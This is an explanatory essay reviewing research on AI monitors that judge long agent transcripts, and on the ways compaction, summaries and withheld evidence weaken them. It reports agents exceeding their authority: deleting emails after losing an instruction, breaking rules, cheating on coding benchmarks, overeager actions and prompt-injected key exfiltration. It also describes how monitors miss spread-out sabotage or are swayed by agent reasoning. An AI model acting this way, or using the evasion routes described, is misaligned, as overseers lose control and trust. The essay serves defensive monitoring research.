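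Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space to remove the distractions, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the facts right next to the question. Finally, they blocked two small open models from attending to the filler, so that the filler added only distance. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy on the four tasks still fell by 8 to 50 percentage points. Larger commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one set of maths problems.

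Even for a judge whose attention never lapses, a fixed limit on false alarms per session becomes harder to meet as sessions get longer. Suppose a judge examines each step separately, wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and flags a session if it flags any step. Over 200 steps, it would flag about 87% of clean sessions. To bring that down to 2%, it could wrongly flag only one harmless step in 10,000. Requiring that much more evidence before flagging a step will also make the judge dismiss more real violations.

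Without such a limit, the errors may be false alarms instead of misses. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 families, to rate transcripts of an agent making bank transfers from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Each malicious transcript had a harmless counterpart that was identical except for the violation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the average ratings of malicious and harmless transcripts shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, some harmless transcripts got higher ratings than malicious ones. Martin and Roger had tuned their prompts to keep false alarms low, which may explain why their long transcripts produced misses instead. In both studies, the verdict depended less on the evidence as transcripts grew longer.

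Some judges work well on long records. In the experiments on leaks between tenants, Xu also buried the leaked detail in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and gave the judges a second run and a rule for comparing the two. Five of seven models held steady or improved as the sessions grew, while the other two lost up to 39 percentage points. The average declined smoothly, a pattern that matched none of the individual models. A company therefore has to test the judge it uses on sessions as long as the ones it receives.

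### Repeated checks, reminders and fine-tuning

One remedy is to check more often during the run. Martin and Roger ran the monitor after an action and again after later ones, each time on the whole transcript so far, so it could judge a dangerous action while that action was still near the end of the text. More frequent checks caught more attacks.

Repeated checks also require more reading. If the monitor rereads a 200-step session from the beginning after every step, it reads about 100 times as much text as it would in a single review. Checking every 20 steps reduces that to 5.5 times. Each check also adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks that each flag 2% of clean sessions would together flag about 18%. The real figure is probably lower, because successive checks read much of the same text and should tend to make the same mistakes. A company would still need to measure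 the false-alarm rate for the whole series.

Another remedy keeps the single review but inserts a reminder after each of the agent's tool calls to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped the monitors find the obvious planted commands, but not the firewall sabotage when it had 300,000 tokens of padding on either side.

Martin and Roger also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, with GPT-4.1 and transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens. One training set contained genuine transcripts with invented one-line attacks. Training on it greatly improved the model's performance on the very similar planted-command test, but brought no statistically significant gain on the firewall test. The other set contained made-up company logs, such as spending approvals, with a policy for the model to enforce. After training on these, the model did slightly better on planted commands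 and worse on the firewall transcripts. More varied logs didn't help either.

The gain on planted commands suggests that the model had some unused ability to classify long transcripts, but it may only have learned to spot an out-of-place command. The researchers considered neither training set good enough for a real monitor. All their attacks fitted into a short stretch of the transcript, and a late reminder or a well-timed check would help much less with a violation spread over the whole session.

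### When a monitor does better with less

If long records overload a judge, a company might try to send only the most useful part. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (ICLR 2026) compared several choices of what to send. Agents carried out ordinary tasks, and in some runs they also had a hidden harmful task. The tests covered office-style assistance in SHADE-Arena, machine-learning work in MLE-Sabotage and short programming problems in BigCodeBench-Sabotage.

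One monitor received only the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls. Another received only its reasoning, which here meant everything else the agent wrote. A third received both. The fourth design, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, used two models. The extractor read the reasoning and the actions and picked out the passages that best supported a suspicion, without giving a verdict. The evaluator then scored those passages, with only a description of the agent's main task for context.

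Some form of filtering beat the combined view in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and environment that the researchers tested. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitoring SHADE-Arena. But the monitor that saw only the actions, without any reasoning, was never the best and came last in five of the eight combinations.

Extract-and-evaluate had its clearest success on the programming problems. With GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and evaluator and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the next-best method. The gain was 19.9 points for the subtler harmful tasks. When the researchers replaced only the evaluator with the stronger GPT-4.1, the lead over the single-monitor designs grew to 31.5 points. This added little cost because the evaluator reads only the excerpts.

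Elsewhere, extract-and-evaluate ranged from clearly better to merely competitive, and the researchers were not ready to recommend it for practical use. Filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better monitors may benefit less from it. But these transcripts were only about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens long, and agents now produce far longer ones.

The volume of text was probably not the main problem at those lengths. The researchers read the transcripts and found that agents often mentioned the harmful task openly in their reasoning, as though it were part of the job. Monitors then treated the task as something the user had requested, even though their input also included the user's actual instructions. This is a reason to remove misleading text as well as surplus text, but doing so raises its own difficulties about what a judge should be allowed to read.

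The amount of reasoning still seemed to matter. For the subtler programming sabotage, a monitor given only the reasoning caught 61.7% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without extended reasoning, and 20.0% with it, when the transcripts were about ten times as long. But with the best available filtering, longer reasoning became an advantage. In all four comparisons, the best monitor of a reasoning agent beat the best monitor of its non-reasoning counterpart.

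These findings are evidence that a company cannot solve the problem just by sending everything to a capable judge. But they do not support sending less, because the extractor needed the full reasoning and actions to choose from, and the most heavily restricted monitor did badly. The benefit came from having one model search the whole record and another judge what it found.

### Why selecting passages helps

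None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, because an excerpt only has to make existing evidence easier for a limited judge to use. The usable information that Xu and colleagues defined has an exact formula. Let Y be whether the session contains a violation, X the record, and V the set of judging rules that the judge could carry out. The usable information in the record is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

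Here H(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from the record. The penalty is larger when the rule gives the true answer a lower probability. H(Y) is the same quantity for predictions made without the record.

When V is restricted, selecting passages can raise this figure, because a simple rule may then be enough to find the answer. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that other transformations of the input often raise it too.

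The definition also assumes that the judge can ignore the record, so the usable information is never negative. Real monitors may not be able to do this. The models that Du and colleagues tested did worse because of blank space, even though it contained no useful information.

Selection has a further advantage under a tight limit on false alarms. In the 200-step example, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless steps ruined the judge's verdicts. An extractor with the same error rate would pass on about two harmless steps per session, and the evaluator could dismiss them. The extractor can therefore flag steps on much weaker evidence than a judge can when a single flagged step raises an alarm.

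Several experiments support this, but the gains vary widely. Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant facts and then answer from that recitation alone. Mistral-7B's score on maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, while GPT-4o gained at most 4 percentage points on a standard test of long documents.

Yang and colleagues had one model extract a list of relevant facts from the bank-transfer transcripts and another judge the list. For most of the violations they studied, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale, even past 50,000 tokens. But they wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, so part of the improvement may come from telling the extractor what to look for. A company can't do that for a violation it hasn't anticipated.

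Claude Haiku 4.5 unexpectedly refused to assess at least 80% of the transcripts in which an agent split a forbidden transfer into smaller payments, at every length. It apparently mistook the task for a request for help with money laundering. Asking first for a neutral list of facts also avoided these refusals.

To find the critical mistake in a failed run, Qi and colleagues showed the model the current step in full, the two before it in less detail, and only an outline of the rest. They kept a suspected error only if the system could quote both the faulty statement and whatever it contradicted. Average accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best of seven models that read the whole run directly. On the longest runs, which averaged 120 steps, it was 24.4% compared with 17.4%. On one other set of runs, Opus 4.6 did better by reading everything. Finding the critical mistake is a different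 task from catching a violation, but these results suggest that much of the difficulty remains even when the model's evidence is carefully selected.

### When the selector misses the passage

In SHADE-Arena, the extractor fairly often treated the harmful task as innocent or made up a justification for it, and so left out the most suspicious passages. The evaluator can't recover passages that the extractor leaves out, so the effect is the same as if the channel had destroyed them.

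Selection can still be worthwhile with an imperfect extractor. Suppose a judge reading the full transcript catches half of all violations, while an evaluator catches 90% of violations when it receives the decisive passage, with the same rate of false alarms. If the extractor finds the passage 80% of the time, the pair catches 72%. For the pair to do better than the single judge, the extractor has to find the passage at least 56% of the time. That might be difficult in a transcript of 800,000 tokens, since the extractor has to search the same long text in which the judge missed half the violations. Du and colleagues found that weaker models often retrieved the wrong material from realistic documents, and then did worse than if they had answered directly.

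An extractor can also report the right facts without the context that makes them alarming. Yang and colleagues' neutral lists sometimes did this with the split payments. Three modest transfers look ordinary unless something in the list connects them, so the second model gave them low suspicion scores.

Extraction is particularly weak against violations spread over many steps, because no single passage may seem worth extracting. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which agents spread a harmful task over several code submissions. Giving monitors more of the accumulated history did not stop these attacks from getting past them. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links from one submission to the next reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection, from 93% to 47%. Like extraction, this monitor selected evidence, but it kept the connections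 between the pieces.

The harm from a selection error depends on where the selection happens. If the remote reviewer receives all 200 steps and its extractor skips step 137, a second extractor or a person can still find that step in the transcript after a customer complains. If the laptop selects the steps to save bandwidth and then deletes the original, no one can recover a step it skipped.

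## Judging an agent from summaries

Before relying on a shortened record, a company needs to know who decided what to keep and whether a reader can still access the original. Both depend on how the record was shortened.

| Form | Who chooses what survives | Can a reader return to the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract: passages copied word for word | A model or program that selects evidence for the judge | Yes, by searching the transcript for the passage, if someone kept it |
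| Summary by an independent model | A model working to the overseer's instructions | If someone kept the transcript, though finding the right step is slow unless the summary cites it |
| Summary by the monitored agent | The agent whose behaviour is in question | Only if the harness saved the history before replacing it |
| Learned numerical compression | A model trained to keep whatever helps it predict the verdict | Not from the numbers, which people can't read |

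An extract, such as the passages selected in extract-and-evaluate monitoring, can leave evidence out, but what it contains is genuine. A summary can also misstate the evidence. An extract of step 137 would contain the outside address, but a summary might describe the step as "synced customer data with the reporting server", which would give the reader no reason to look further.

A summary by an independent author may also be meant for someone other than the judge. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a second, cheaper model to trim a coding agent's history as it worked. This cut the text the agent had to reread by 40% to 60% without hurting its performance. In one example, the second model shrank a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 by keeping the one failing test and replacing the rest with a note that most of the others had passed.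 It also removed "expired" material, such as files the agent had opened during a search and no longer needed. A judge checking whether the agent had read files it shouldn't have would need that material.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic has used independent summaries to monitor real customers. In October 2024 it released computer use, which lets its Claude models carry out tasks by operating a computer. The usual way to monitor such a product is to run a classifier on each interaction, but Anthropic couldn't list every harm in advance, and some harms appear only when many interactions are put together. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a system that works alongside the classifiers:

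1. A language model reads one prompt and its response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
2. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing and analyses possible harms.
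3. The model also assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies. Its instructions tell it to flag overtly harmful use even if no definition covers it. The system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.
4. The usage summary cites representative interactions, so that a person can find the originals.
5. Staff review the users whose harm tier is high enough. A reviewer who agrees that the usage summary suggests a violation reads the cited originals and a random sample of the user's other prompts. If these confirm it, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

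All this happens after Anthropic has received the full record, so a bad summary doesn't necessarily destroy evidence. The summaries also have the same access restrictions as the conversations they describe.

The second stage can reveal harms that no single record shows. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Suppose 10% of a genuine tester's requests involve clicking an advertisement, compared with 30% of a click farm's. For a single request, the TV is 0.2, so no judge can exceed 60% balanced accuracy. Over 100 independent requests, the tester would average 10 that involve clicking an advertisement, and the click farm 30. A judge that flagged every user with 19 or more would classify each type of user correctly over 99% of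 the time.

But the second model can count only what the first one wrote down. If the interaction summaries record that Claude "clicked a button as part of a test", without mentioning that the button was on an advertisement, the second model can't detect the pattern. Asking the first model for the same facts about every interaction makes this less likely. A usage summary of one account also can't show a pattern that exists only across several accounts. Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users, but it doesn't examine individual users in the same depth.

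### What the quality ratings measured

Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of interaction summaries with the original conversations, which came from both real traffic and the company's own attempts at misuse. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. Of these, 96% got "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% were complete enough.

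These are good results for ordinary interactions, but they don't measure how often rare, concealed evidence survives. If one in 100 sampled interactions had contained a hidden violation, the summarizer could have left out all of them and still scored 99% for completeness. The attempts at misuse probably made violations more common in the sample than in normal traffic, but Sumers and colleagues don't report a separate score for those attempts.

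The ratings also depend on raters noticing what is missing. A rater comparing a summary of a few hundred tokens with an original a thousand times as long can easily overlook the same line the summarizer did, and would then rate the summary complete.

Anthropic found usage summaries harder to evaluate. Reviewers opened the originals only if they first agreed that the summary looked bad, and the researchers checked the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments. They found the summaries highly reliable, but the comparison probably left out any violation that no summary mentioned.

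A more direct test would plant known facts in long records and count how many appear in the summaries. Researchers have done this for the summaries that agents write for themselves, using users' restrictions on the agents as the planted facts, and the results were much worse.

### A lost instruction

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's session approaches that limit, the harness usually prompts the model to summarize its work so far and discards the older history, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it is now standard in coding agents.

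In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting emails and continued while Yue messaged it to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue explained that the inbox's size had triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." Yue's diagnosis may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

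*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions to 13, so compaction accounts for much of the problem but not all of it.

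Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern when testing seven models on rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time on average, although two almost never did. Chen had other models check 81 of the compacted sessions to see whether the rule had survived. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

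The agent that made the mistake was often not to blame. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Summary length also mattered, since raising Chen's deliberately tight limit from 15 words to 300 lowered the average violation rate from 28% to 7%.

### Rules that the judge can't see

None of these experiments tested a judge, but a judge that reads only the compacted history would lack the same rules. It might still recognize violations of general safety norms, such as not exposing secret keys. In Chen's tests, compaction raised these violations by only 6 percentage points because models tend to refuse such actions without being told, and a judge should recognize them for the same reason. For rules specific to one organization, the increase was 50 points. Deleting an email or buying something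 for $150 is normal unless someone has forbidden it, so a judge without the rule would have no reason to flag it.

More capable models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the reference. The harness's summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still dropped about one of the three rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that disappears usually stays lost. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing an average of 2.73 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's were missing 0.51.

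In 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 constraints. The loss was very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Summaries lose prohibitions more often than other instructions, and prohibitions are the instructions that matter most for a safety check. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can also work out what it was building by rereading its files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

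Wang and colleagues measured a much greater loss, with summaries keeping only 17% of restrictions on average. They mostly tested smaller models and stated each restriction once, at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens that was often stitched together from unrelated conversations. Their figure therefore probably overstates the loss for the best current agents. In both studies, though, instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

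Letting the monitored agent write the judge's evidence also creates a conflict of interest. In the programming task, cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, because an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. They didn't test this, but judging an agent from its own summary requires assuming that this never happens.

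The company may not notice any of this from the quality of the agent's work. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores.

The harness can avoid the problem for the judge by saving each step as it happens, before any compaction. One method that Salle and colleagues tested writes the full history to a file before compacting it. This didn't improve the agents' scores, but it would give a later reviewer the record they need, provided the agent can't edit the file.

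Wang and colleagues propose a smaller addition. A small language model reads each message from the user and copies any restriction into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every compacted history. The list kept over 90% of restrictions in all three main settings, and models followed those restrictions 93% to 96% of the time. A judge could use the same list. However, because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a policy the agent loaded from a company document. Chen found that compaction erodes those policies too.

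### Reasoning that outsiders get only in summary

An employer or outside auditor can save every step on the laptop and still lack the agent's original reasoning, because the largest providers don't send it from their servers.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its models, explains that no setting gives outside developers the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, send no reasoning text by default, so a harness has to request the summary. The model may refuse if asked to put its reasoning in its answer instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a similar arrangement in which developers can't see the raw reasoning and receive a summary only if they ask for one.

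Both companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the developer can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from it. An employer that saves these blocks has a complete copy of the reasoning but can't read it. An investigator would need the provider's help to compare the summary with the original. OpenAI's own compaction service also returns its summaries encrypted, so an outside monitor can't check which rules the summary kept.

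This limits how far research on reading agents' reasoning applies to outside monitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the agent in some of the sabotage tests where a monitor given only the reasoning sometimes did best. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, that model returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. A company that repeated the experiment with a current model would be testing both the monitor and the provider's summarizer. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may well be enough to follow an agent's plan, but a summary might leave out a passing remark about an unfamiliar address.

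The provider's own monitors don't have this problem, because the chain of thought originates on the provider's server, one step up the channel from the laptop.

### Why TRACE keeps the transcript

A judge with the whole transcript may still need help reading it. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, uses a compressed version of the transcript as a guide to the original. It has two parts, a Compressor and a Reader, which are copies of the same small language model.

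The Compressor reads the entire transcript, followed by 16 extra tokens that don't stand for any words. Each of these tokens can draw on any part of the transcript, and the Compressor outputs 16 lists of numbers. The Reader then receives the transcript with the 16 lists attached to the end and estimates the probability that the session was unsafe. The system is trained only on whether each session was safe or unsafe, so the Compressor learns to keep whatever improves that estimate.

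The lists are meant to direct the Reader's attention to risky passages that are far apart in the transcript, but they add no evidence to it. Hong and colleagues kept the raw transcript because compression discards detail, and a Reader with only the lists could miss a decisive local fact. TRACE therefore does not reduce what the channel has to carry. It also used about twice as much memory as an ordinary fine-tuned model in their tests.

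Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and with MAGE, which relies on a running memory. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes MAGE, now under the name ShadowMem. As the agent works, a separate model updates a short text of security-relevant facts, discards everything else and bases its verdicts on that text. Unlike the agent's own compacted history, this memory exists only for the safety check. These are the average accuracies on three sets of agent transcripts, using Qwen3-8B as the underlying model:

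| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE was the most accurate on all three sets with each of the four models in the main comparison, but its lead was often small. In extra single runs with two older Qwen models, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on R-Judge, where most transcripts have only two or three turns.

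Removing the compressed lists lowered accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. A large drop is unsurprising, because the Reader's own model had received no training apart from a final scoring layer and had little else to use. A fairer test replaced the lists with those from a different transcript of similar length with the same correct verdict. This lowered accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench from 92.1% to 82.5%, so the Reader was using information specific to the transcript it was judging.

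The gap between TRACE and MAGE was much wider in a test of longer texts. Hong and colleagues took 200 cases of more than 8,000 words from a benchmark called LongSafety and cut them into paragraphs of about 100 words. They had GPT-4o mini score each paragraph's relevance to the safety issue, then rebuilt the texts at eight lengths with the most relevant paragraphs first. TRACE's score on the benchmark's safety measure fell from about 79% at the shortest length to 76% at the longest, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%.

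This was a stress test that presented the text in an artificial order. MAGE received the most important evidence first and then had to keep it through thousands of less relevant words, in a memory of only 512 tokens. A larger memory might have done better. Even the longest texts also fit within the experiments' 32,000-token limit on transcripts, so TRACE's Reader could receive them in full. A coding session of 500,000 tokens would not fit.

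Still, there is a good reason to expect a running memory to struggle. It has to decide whether to keep a fact before later events show why the fact matters. Hong and colleagues checked this on another set of LongSafety cases, sorted by how the evidence was spread:

| Evidence | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| A few risky passages in a long, harmless text | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| An early clue that matters only at least four turns later | 51.8% | 71.2% |
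| Passages that are harmless separately but not together | 49.6% | 69.5% |

TRACE's advantage roughly doubled in the last two rows, where the significance of a passage depends on other parts of the record. However, TRACE compresses the finished transcript, so it can't support a blocking check at every step as a running memory can. Hong and colleagues leave a version for sessions still in progress to future work.

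Even with the full transcript, TRACE missed some unsafe sessions. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained a request for the user's travel plans. The agent looked them up and sent them to a third party. TRACE judged the session safe, although the request, the lookup and the recipient's address were all in the transcript. A person investigating that verdict couldn't learn the reason for it from the 16 lists of numbers, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes auditing harder.

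### Labels that link back to the source

Transect, an open-source tool from AISI, also keeps the original record, but summarises it in labels that people can read and check. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) designed it for agent tests whose transcripts are too long for anyone to read in full.

Transect puts the whole run on a timeline, with one turn for each output of the main agent. Simple programs mark events that the transcript records, such as compactions and messages from the operator. Language models then label what the agent was doing, using categories that the evaluators define beforehand. Each label links to the turns it describes, and the software stores the prompts and answers used to produce it.

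Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent and its sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge, labelling each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. The judge labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses, which suggested that the agent had spent little effort on new ideas.

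Links make wrong labels easy to catch. If a label marks a turn as the one where the agent formed a hypothesis, a reviewer can open that turn and check. On the laptop, the link from a label such as "sent customer data outside the company" would take the reviewer to step 137, where they could confirm it within a minute from the address and the customer lines. If the upload had gone to the company's own backup server, the reviewer could see just as quickly that it was harmless.

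A reviewer can follow a label back to the output it describes, but can't find unlabelled behaviour this way. Each output received only one main label, so hypothesis-forming that happened alongside other work could have gone unmarked, and Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. If the judge had labelled step 137 "routine file sync", a reviewer looking for leaks would have had no reason to open it. Repeating the judgment wouldn't necessarily help. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement shows a label is stable, but that checking whether it is correct requires a comparison with something like independent expert labels.

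A link also can't lead to an event that the transcript didn't record. Pilditch and colleagues traced 922 cases in which one agent session accessed a file that another had written. The purpose of 558 of them remained unclear, and the tracing missed some exchanges made through shell commands and direct messages. Transect also labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

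Random checks can find some of the missing labels. In Transect, a second model can review a random selection of labels as well as the doubtful ones, much as Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample of a user's prompts. This works well for common mistakes, but a reviewer who rereads 20 of 580 outputs at random has only about a 3% chance of reading the single harmful one.

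## Evidence withheld from the judge on purpose

Some designers deliberately withhold evidence that the judge could have used. In a coding agent's transcript, the user writes the requests, the agent writes commands and explanations, and strangers write many of the web pages and files that the agent's tools return. All of this may help the judge, but the agent's explanations could also mislead the judge, and a stranger's web page could contain instructions aimed at any model that reads it.

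Anthropic withholds both kinds of text from the judge in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked users to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention to them over time. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether a risky action can go ahead. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

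For this withholding to improve the verdicts, three things have to be true:

1. The agent's prose or the tools' results sometimes lead a judge to pass an action that it would otherwise block.
2. The user's messages and the agent's tool calls usually contain enough evidence to judge the action.
3. Withholding the rest prevents more harm than it causes.

Withholding evidence would never help a perfect judge, which would give a self-serving explanation only the weight it deserved. The case for withholding therefore depends on the weaknesses of real judges.

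### What the auto mode classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out everything else the agent writes, including its reasoning and the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls, as well as all tool results.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run automatically, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review and undo later. The classifier judges most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends user rules that let Claude Code run any program without asking, so that the riskiest commands still reach the classifier.

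The classifier's instructions require it to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It also has to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches from a shared server.

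At step 137 in the laptop example, whether the classifier could recognize the leak would depend on where the sync script came from. If the agent wrote the script during the session, the tool call that created it contains the upload code, and the classifier could recognize the leak. If the script was already in the project and the agent only read it, the contents arrived as a tool result, and the classifier would receive only the command that starts the script. Stripping the script's printed output makes no difference here, because a blocking check runs before there is any output.

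### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same input again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic published these error rates for the March 2026 version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
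|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user approved, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The second stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught. Balanced accuracy on the two real test sets falls slightly, from 92.5% for the filter alone to 91.3% for both stages. But in a session with 200 tool calls like those in the test, the filter alone would wrongly block about 17 calls, while the two stages together would wrongly block about one.

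Each remaining false alarm causes little disruption, because Claude Code gives the agent the classifier's reason for blocking the action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, or the session ends if nobody is available.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test.

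In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Most of these misses therefore came from misusing the available evidence, and the stripped text might not have prevented them. This supports the claim that user messages and tool calls are usually enough, at least for the kinds of action tested.

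### Whether an agent's prose misleads the judge

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tested the danger of persuasion directly, using models whose training had led them to produce motivated reasoning, in which they justify an answer that breaks the rules they were given. The researchers showed small monitor models the rules and the final answer, with and without the reasoning. In some cases the monitor correctly flagged the answer alone but passed it after also reading the reasoning. These cases became more common as training went on.

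This kind of persuasion is particularly damaging to a check with several stages. If the reasoning leads a small monitor to pass a case, the case never reaches the larger model that might have caught the problem. Auto mode's fast filter would have the same weakness if it read the agent's explanations.

However, a count of misled verdicts leaves out the cases where the reasoning helped a monitor catch something, so it can't show whether reasoning does more harm than good. Larger monitors may also be harder to mislead. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue. In that situation, deleting the reasoning would remove that clue along with the misleading text.

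Anthropic compared different inputs on its own classifier, although it published no figures for the comparison:

| Input to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The design Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse on the overeager actions |
| Tool calls alone | Fewest misses, but blocked actions that users had plainly requested |

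The comparison measures the net effect that matters. On these cases the extra text did more harm than good, but the comparison doesn't show why. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Either explanation could account for the result, since long records impair judges even when the extra text is neutral. The test also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. Adding them separately, and replacing them with neutral text of the same length, would help settle both questions.

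The result for tool calls alone shows the value of the user's messages. Without them, a judge can see that a command deletes a database but can't tell whether the user asked for that.

### Hostile instructions in tool results

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A classifier that read the same material could also be misled by them and approve the resulting action.

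Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs to read such text. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the command that sends the keys. The user didn't ask for that, so the classifier should block it whatever the agent's reason.

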